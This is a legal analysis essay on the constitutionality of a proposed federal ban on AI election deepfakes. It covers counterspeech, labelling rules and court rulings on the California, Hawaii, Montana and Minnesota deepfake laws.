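The critics' most persuasive example is a deepfake that quoted its subject accurately. In May 2022 Bo Hines, a congressional candidate in North Carolina, demanded that media outlets stop airing an opponent's ad in which a deepfake of him said, "I'm a lot more liberal on certain social issues." Hines had said this, and a 2017 article had quoted him. TechFreedom and its co-signatories argue that the ban would still forbid the ad. The word "materially" in the bill might exempt the ad, but the bill doesn't require the overall message to be false. The groups point out that a federal appeals court had ruled against a North Carolina election libel law partly because the law allowed punishment for true statements.

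They compare the Hines ad with one that the Biden campaign ran in 2020. Its editors cut more than a dozen sentences from a Trump speech so that he seemed to call COVID-19 a hoax. The editing did not require AI, so the ban would not cover an ad like this. Although its footage was real, the Biden ad arguably misled voters more than the ad by Hines's opponent, which put accurate words into a false recording.

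The groups also object that the ban covers a deepfake sent to a relative as well as one broadcast to millions, and that it applies throughout a campaign. Courts have faulted earlier laws on election lies for both kinds of breadth. Cohn added that campaigns sometimes alter a recording to express an opinion. Mitt Romney's campaign cut a 2012 speech by Barack Obama so that Obama seemed to belittle business owners, then defended the edit as a fair account of Obama's views. If an editor used AI to do the same thing, the ban might treat a hostile interpretation as a forgery.

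Loewenstein answers that the ban is already narrow. It covers only AI-made material, requires knowledge and an electoral or fundraising purpose, and exempts satire and some news coverage. She also thinks Congress has a good reason to treat AI differently, because a wholly invented recording has no original to check it against, whereas anyone who doubts a spliced clip can look for the full speech. Extending the ban to every misleading edit would restrict far more speech and make the ban easier to attack as overbroad.

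Her defence of singling out AI is reasonable for invented recordings but weaker for real recordings altered with AI, which the bill also covers and which do have originals. The knowledge requirement protects people who are honestly mistaken, but it would not help Hines's opponent if his campaign knew it was using a synthetic voice. Minnesota's officials had also relied on a knowledge requirement in *281 Care Committee*, and it did not save their law. The purpose requirement does not exclude private messages, because someone who sends a deepfake to a cousin may well be trying to change the cousin's vote.

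Cohn warned that no technology could reliably detect AI-made media, so a candidate could sue over any unwelcome video and claim it was fake. The high standard of proof, clear and convincing evidence, makes such a claim harder to win, but the defendant still has to pay for a lawyer. Cohn noted that the 2023 text let a successful defendant recover legal fees in a suit for damages but not in one for an injunction.

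Vagueness was one of Senator Fischer's main complaints, but it plays little part in the groups' letter and may be a weaker argument than overbreadth. In 2026 the Eighth Circuit rejected a vagueness challenge to undefined words such as "impede" and "interfere" because people of ordinary intelligence can understand them. A court might reject a challenge to "materially" for the same reason.

### Counterspeech is a less restrictive remedy

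Even a well-drafted ban fails strict scrutiny if something less restrictive would work. The critics' alternative is counterspeech, which Kennedy relied on in *Alvarez*. People had begun to see Alvarez as a phony before the FBI investigated him. Once his lie became public, the press reported it and a fellow board member called for his resignation.

Courts have since applied this reasoning to election lies. In *281 Care Committee*, the judges thought counterspeech might be most effective in politics, where opponents have every reason to respond. They also worried that anyone could file a complaint accusing a campaign of lying, and that the accusation would make news before an official had decided whether it had merit.

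*Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* raised the same problem in Ohio. An anti-abortion group said that Representative Steven Driehaus had supported "taxpayer-funded abortions" by voting for the Affordable Care Act, and he filed a complaint under a state law against false campaign statements. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, struck the law down in 2016. Stewart and Littau explain that the law did not screen out frivolous complaints before a hearing, that it covered trivial falsehoods, and that a final decision might come only after the election. Massachusetts's highest court had struck down a similar law in 2015, in a case where a candidate called a press conference to suggest that his opponent's brochures could put her "behind bars".

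The proposed ban differs from these laws in two ways that help its defenders. First, whether Driehaus appeared in a particular video is a question of fact, while whether a vote for a health law amounts to support for taxpayer-funded abortion is a political argument, and voters can follow both sides of it. Second, the federal ban would let only the affected candidates sue, rather than any citizen. But candidates brought the complaints in both Ohio and Massachusetts, so this limit would exclude many potential complainants but not those with the strongest motive to misuse the law.

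Loewenstein argues that counterspeech fails when voters cannot tell which recording is authentic, because a denial is then just another claim. The critics reply that people have exposed most political deepfakes. Both could be right about different cases. A president can deny a fake on national television within an hour, while a little-known House candidate may struggle to get a denial reported. As Amy Cohen observed at the forum, people also keep sharing images after they have been debunked.

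The timing of a fake matters more than its quality. Loewenstein imagines a deepfake, released just before an election, in which a candidate drops out and endorses a rival. Justice Louis Brandeis, whom the critics quote in their letter, allowed an exception for such a case when he wrote in 1927 that the remedy is more speech "if there be time" to expose the falsehood. Cohn accepted that counterspeech might be inadequate very close to a vote, but he thought this period was shrinking because corrections can spread as fast as lies.

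This is the best argument for some kind of ban, but it does not justify the one in the bill, which applies just as much a year before the vote. If a deepfake appears two days before the vote, a candidate who cannot get a denial to voters in time may not get a lawful injunction in time either, and damages awarded the following year will not change the result. The threat of those damages might still deter a campaign that expects to be identified as the source.

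### Narrower rules

Cohn acknowledged to the senators that the government has "significant latitude" to punish false statements about voting places, times and procedures, and said that existing laws already cover such lies when AI produces them. The Supreme Court said in 2018 that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. The federal court that ruled against Burkman and Wohl over their robocalls applied only intermediate scrutiny.

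The Eighth Circuit's 2026 ruling makes this alternative less secure than it looked. The Minnesota Voters Alliance wanted to keep saying that felons still under state supervision cannot vote. A state statute lets them vote once they leave prison, but the Alliance believes the state constitution forbids it. The Eighth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and ordered a preliminary injunction protecting the group and its members. The judges reasoned that Minnesota could have contacted the affected felons instead, since it had their names and contact details.

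The ACLU of Minnesota had filed a brief on the state's side, although the national ACLU signed the letter against the deepfake ban. The court did not strike down the whole law, so the state may still be able to punish someone who knowingly gives voters the wrong election date. A law limited to simple facts like the date would be safer than one that also covers disputes about who is eligible to vote.

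Labels are another option. Stewart and Littau think disclosure rules are perhaps the state measures most likely to survive, and they also favour watermarks from AI companies and labels from online services. Cohn was more doubtful, arguing that a general interest in informing voters does not justify compelled speech. He also shared Huddleston's objection to putting a notice on every minor use of AI.

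Loewenstein would keep the ban but narrow it. She recommends Michigan's wording, which requires intent to harm a candidate's prospects and to change votes by deceiving people into believing the depicted events happened. She would limit the ban to the 60 days before a primary and the 90 days before a general election. To reduce the risk of partisan enforcement, she suggests having an independent agency enforce the ban, such as the Federal Election Commission, though the commission is a poor choice while it has too few members to act.

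Requiring intent to deceive is her most useful addition, because it would probably protect an honest re-creation of a candidate's real words. The time limit is harder to assess. Loewenstein cites *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court's 2010 decision on corporate political spending, in support of it, while Stewart and Littau cite the same case to question such limits. The Court struck down a ban on corporate-funded election messages shortly before a vote but upheld disclosure rules for them, so the decision supports a temporary labelling rule more than a temporary ban. Even with a time limit, Congress would need evidence that deepfakes released just before a vote mislead voters whom a prompt denial cannot reach.

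## How courts have ruled on similar state laws

While the bill stalled in Congress, states passed their own laws on election deepfakes, and 31 states had them by mid-2026. Courts therefore first considered the constitutional question in cases about those state laws. Federal trial judges have ruled against California, Hawaii and Montana. Minnesota can still enforce its ban, but the courts that ruled in its favour did not decide whether the ban violates the First Amendment.

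### California's ban

On 17 September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2839, which applied to people who distribute election deepfakes, and AB 2655, which applied to the large platforms that host them. Newsom had already said that Kohls's parody of Harris should be illegal. Kohls sued minutes after the signing, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page kept by his lawyers. The Babylon Bee, a satire website that had made its own mock campaign ads, later joined the case, as did Kelly Chang Rickert, who posts political humour.

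AB 2839 covered digitally made or altered media that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record. It banned falsely showing a candidate doing or saying something if this was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances of winning. It also banned fakes of election officials, ballots and voting machines that were likely to undermine confidence in a result. Anyone who received such a fake could sue whoever had posted or reposted it.

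Judge John Mendez suspended AB 2839 in October 2024 and ruled against it permanently on 29 August 2025. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), he found that the law was content-based because it singled out subjects such as candidates and voting equipment. He wrote that it also discriminated by viewpoint, since it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one. It discriminated by speaker too, because broadcasters, and candidates who made fakes of themselves, could publish deceptive material with a label, while most other people could not.

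California compared the forbidden deepfakes to fraud and defamation. Mendez replied that AB 2839 did not require anyone to have relied on the lie or been harmed by it, and that it let almost anyone sue, whereas only the person harmed can sue for defamation. Butler and Kortz (2025) supported the state in *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center*, written on behalf of that privacy group. By Mendez's account, they compared AB 2839 to laws against impersonating officials and misusing a person's likeness, but conceded that it "sweeps more broadly". Their comparison resembles Loewenstein's argument about counterfeit speech and could justify at most part of the law.

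Mendez agreed with California on one point that critics of the federal bill dispute, that political deepfakes put elections at risk and the state had a compelling interest in regulating them. He cited the New Hampshire robocalls and the state's expert, who said that deepfakes can affect how people vote and whether they trust the result. In the challengers' brief, *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee*, Bursch, Scruggs and colleagues (2026) cite an expert who found that deepfakes had small or statistically insignificant effects compared with false text. They add that California's own expert called the research on viewers limited. A judge who required proof of a direct causal link, as the Eighth Circuit has done, might not have accepted the state's case.

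AB 2839 failed because California had not shown that milder measures would be inadequate. Mendez pointed to existing claims for defamation, invasion of privacy and copyright infringement, and to public education about AI. The state's expert argued that deepfakes spread too quickly for governments to counteract. The challengers' expert answered that crowdsourced fact-checking, such as the Community Notes that users add to posts on X, already works on a large scale. Mendez found that the state had no substantial evidence against this.

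Mendez also suggested narrower laws. California could forbid false speech that actually causes voter intimidation or interference, or demonstrably false statements about when, where and how to vote. It could also let only candidates sue, and only over unprotected false speech that had actually harmed them. These suggestions would leave a gap, because a law about polling times would not help a candidate who is shown saying something they never said. Mendez did not consider whether a ban limited to the last few days of a campaign might survive.

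Mendez also found the law vague. An AI-generated video of a candidate calling for open borders might please her supporters and repel other voters, so its maker could not tell whether it was likely to harm her chances. Although he found the whole law unconstitutional, his injunction protects only the named challengers.

### Satire and compulsory labels

AB 2839 allowed satire only if it carried a label. California argued that the law did not cover the challengers' videos anyway, because parody does not purport to be an authentic record. But its lawyers had earlier said that a voter could have believed the Harris video was real, and at the final hearing they took no position on whether the law covered it. Mendez found that ordinary people had mistaken the challengers' videos for real ones, so the law covered them.

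Mendez wrote that requiring a label on parody "would kill the joke". The label had to state that the material "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody", in type so large that it would have filled the screen on many videos.

California asked the judge to treat the label as a campaign-finance disclosure, which would have meant a milder test than strict scrutiny. He refused, partly because satire is creative expression. He also cited Ninth Circuit precedent applying strict scrutiny even to pure transparency rules if they compel non-commercial speech. The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for California, Hawaii, Montana and several other western states.

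The state then proposed dropping the type-size rule. Mendez answered that this would leave a law requiring labels on satire but not on fakes meant to deceive. His objection applies only because the rest of the law had been struck down, since the original statute banned most deceptive fakes outright. But it suggests that a label requirement might be easier to defend if it covered deceptive media in general.

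### The platform law and the Ninth Circuit appeal

AB 2655 required platforms with at least a million users in California to let users report deceptive election media and to answer each report within 36 hours. Platforms also had to remove some of the reported material within 72 hours and label other material. Candidates and officials could ask a court to make a platform comply.

Mendez ruled against AB 2655 from the bench on 5 August 2025 and entered judgment on 20 August. He relied on Section 230, not the First Amendment. Section 230 overrides state laws that treat a platform as the publisher of its users' posts. He reasoned that removing and labelling posts are things publishers do, so a state cannot punish a platform for failing to do them. A California Senate committee had warned before the law passed that it would probably face a Section 230 challenge.

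The state appealed on 19 September 2025, in case No. 25-6138. In their briefs, the challengers treat the appeal as covering only AB 2655, which would leave the AB 2839 ruling in place. California argues that AB 2655 does not treat platforms as publishers, because it gives them no choice about whether to remove the material it covers. Kurtzberg, Abrams and colleagues (2026) reply in *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* that taking away this choice is exactly what Section 230 forbids.

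Ari Cohn, who represented TechFreedom at the Senate forum, now works for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression. Cohn (2026), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom*, calls the state's argument "chutzpah". He has the stronger argument, because if a state could avoid Section 230 by making removal mandatory, the strictest laws would be the ones exempt from it.

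Bursch and colleagues also ask the Ninth Circuit to rule that AB 2655 violates the First Amendment, but the court can decide the appeal without doing so. California has agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any online service that Section 230 covers. That agreement ends if the Ninth Circuit vacates the Section 230 judgment, and the free speech claims could then be revived. The challengers filed their answers in March 2026, and the court appears not to have ruled by early December.

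The appeal matters for the federal bill, which does not amend Section 230. Kurtzberg and colleagues note that the Ninth Circuit has also applied Section 230 immunity to claims under federal statutes, so a candidate who sued a platform under the bill might face the same defence.

### Hawaii

Hawaii's Act 191 made it illegal to recklessly distribute a deceptive political advertisement in disregard of the risk that it would harm a candidate or change how people voted. It applied from the start of February until the general election in each even-numbered year, and carried criminal and civil penalties.

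The Act allowed the advertisement if it carried a label. On a video, the label had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. Anyone who altered an existing recording also had to cite the original. The Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident who had shared the Bee's posts, challenged the Act, according to The Washington Times (2026).

Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's Act on 30 January 2026. *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes her reasoning at length. She found that the Act went beyond defamation and fraud because it required only a risk of harm. Hawaii accepted that less restrictive alternatives existed but said they would be less effective. But its expert agreed that media literacy helps people recognise deepfakes, and his main reservation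 seemed to be the cost. Park answered that a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency.

That answers the objection about cost but not the one about time, since a literacy programme cannot correct a particular fake just before an election. The experts disagreed about whether counterspeech could work quickly enough. Park thought counterspeech appeared viable, and Hawaii had the burden of proving that it was not.

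She also found the Act vague, because speakers had to guess how officials would assess the risk that an advertisement would harm a candidate. Hawaii agreed in May 2026 to settle the case and pay more than $118,000 in legal fees, according to *The Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, a page by the challengers' lawyers at Alliance Defending Freedom.

### Montana

Montana also allowed deepfakes that carried a label. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) describes the law as a disclaimer requirement for negative political ads. Dan Bartel, a former Republican state legislator, and his political committee, Accountability in State Government, challenged the law. Two of their mailers criticised bills that candidates had supported, using realistic AI-made images of those candidates wearing pronoun pins and waving pride flags. A third showed a candidate holding a petrol pump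 that priced fuel at an arm and a leg, after a vote to raise the fuel tax.

Three candidates complained to the state's Commissioner of Political Practices, who opened an investigation. Just before the court hearing, he conceded that the mailers were protected satire, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*. Judge Susan Watters held that his promise to dismiss the complaints did not end the case.

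On 16 September 2026 she granted a preliminary injunction, which means she thought the challengers would probably win but had not reached a final decision. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, she reasoned that the law discriminated by content and viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored to the compelling interest of protecting elections. She limited the order to Bartel and his committee, so it did not stop Montana from enforcing the law against anyone else. For this limit she cited *Trump v. CASA*, the Supreme Court's 2025 decision against injunctions that protect people outside a lawsuit. Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* that the order freed Bartel and his committee to run their planned ads before the November election.

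Montana's law would have required Bartel's mailers to carry a notice that the image depicted speech or conduct that "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". Because the notice would have appeared beside a criticism of a real vote, some readers might have concluded that the vote was invented too. But a voter could easily have believed that the candidate really had waved the flag. A notice saying only that AI had altered the photograph would have corrected that mistake without casting doubt on the voting record.

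### Minnesota

Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, sued over Minnesota's 2023 ban in September 2024. On 9 February 2026, the Eighth Circuit refused to suspend the ban while the case continued. It reasoned that Franson had undercut her claim of urgency by waiting 16 months after the law passed to ask for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

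X Corp. lost an early motion in its own challenge in December 2025 for lack of standing, the direct stake in a dispute that a challenger must show before a court will rule on it. Neither decision addressed whether the ban is constitutional. A judge who rules on that question will have to follow the Eighth Circuit's precedents on false political speech, which require strict scrutiny.

### How the federal bill compares

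The bill differs from the three laws that lost in court, and some of the differences are to its advantage. The entries for Montana are based on *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) by Monforton and Schulman, who represent Bartel.

| | Federal bill | California AB 2839 | Hawaii Act 191 | Montana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of mind | Knowing, and aiming to influence an election or raise money | Knowing, with malice | Reckless | Knew or should have known |
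| Required harm | None | Likely harm to a candidate or to confidence in the result | Risk of harming a candidate or changing votes | None, but the maker must intend to injure or deceive |
| Time window | None | 120 days before an election, sometimes longer | February to the general election in even-numbered years | 60 days before voting starts |
| Satire exemption | Yes | Only with a label | None | Yes |
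| Labels | A label does not exempt a fake | Required on satire and on candidates' fakes of themselves | A label exempts a fake | A label exempts a fake |
| Who may sue | Affected candidates | Any recipient, and the state | Private parties, not only harmed candidates | Candidates and parties |
| Criminal penalties | None of its own | None | Yes | Yes |

The bill avoids the viewpoint discrimination in California's law because it covers flattering fakes as well as damaging ones. It does not force satirists to add a label, and it sets a higher knowledge requirement for liability than the Hawaii and Montana laws do. Only candidates can sue under it, which is part of what Mendez recommended. But he meant candidates harmed by unprotected speech, and the bill does not require harm.

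That omission is the bill's most serious weakness under these rulings. Mendez and Park both held that a likelihood or risk of harm was not enough to bring a law within the exceptions for fraud and defamation, and the bill requires even less. It also has no time limit, so it restricts speech for longer than any of the three state laws. A judge could point to the same alternatives, including counterspeech and defamation suits. The bill's conditional exemptions for news organisations might also count as speaker discrimination, since Mendez objected to AB 2839's easier rules for broadcasters.

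Under Mendez's reasoning, adding Michigan's harm requirement, as Loewenstein recommends, would introduce viewpoint discrimination, because a fake intended to help a candidate would remain legal. Congress could instead keep only the bill's requirement of intent to deceive voters, whichever candidate benefits. This would make the bill narrower without favouring either side.

The bill is less vulnerable to a vagueness challenge because it does not require speakers to predict how a video will affect a candidate's chances, which was the main problem with the California and Hawaii laws. Its undefined exemption for parody could still cause problems, as California's uncertainty about Kohls's video suggests.

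The bill adds no criminal penalties, but the Federal Election Campaign Act already imposes them for some knowing and wilful violations that involve campaign spending. A costly deepfake ad might therefore expose its sponsor to prosecution.

### Whether labels are on safe ground

Klobuchar said that the Supreme Court has repeatedly upheld disclosure laws. This is true of laws that make political advertisers say who paid, but the case law gives less support to AI labels. An AI label gives different information, and Mendez rejected the comparison with campaign finance when California relied on it. The Hawaii and Montana laws also lost in court, although both let people publish a deepfake if they labelled it.

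Her labelling bill, S. 3875, still has a better chance in court than those laws. It would apply to political ads whether they praised or attacked a candidate, and it would not single out satire. But it would cover ads substantially generated by AI even when they mislead nobody, so a court applying strict scrutiny could find it too broad. Much would depend on whether judges likened the notice to a "paid for by" line or to the label on Kohls's parody. A short notice in ordinary type would help the government's case because it would leave the sponsor's message intact.
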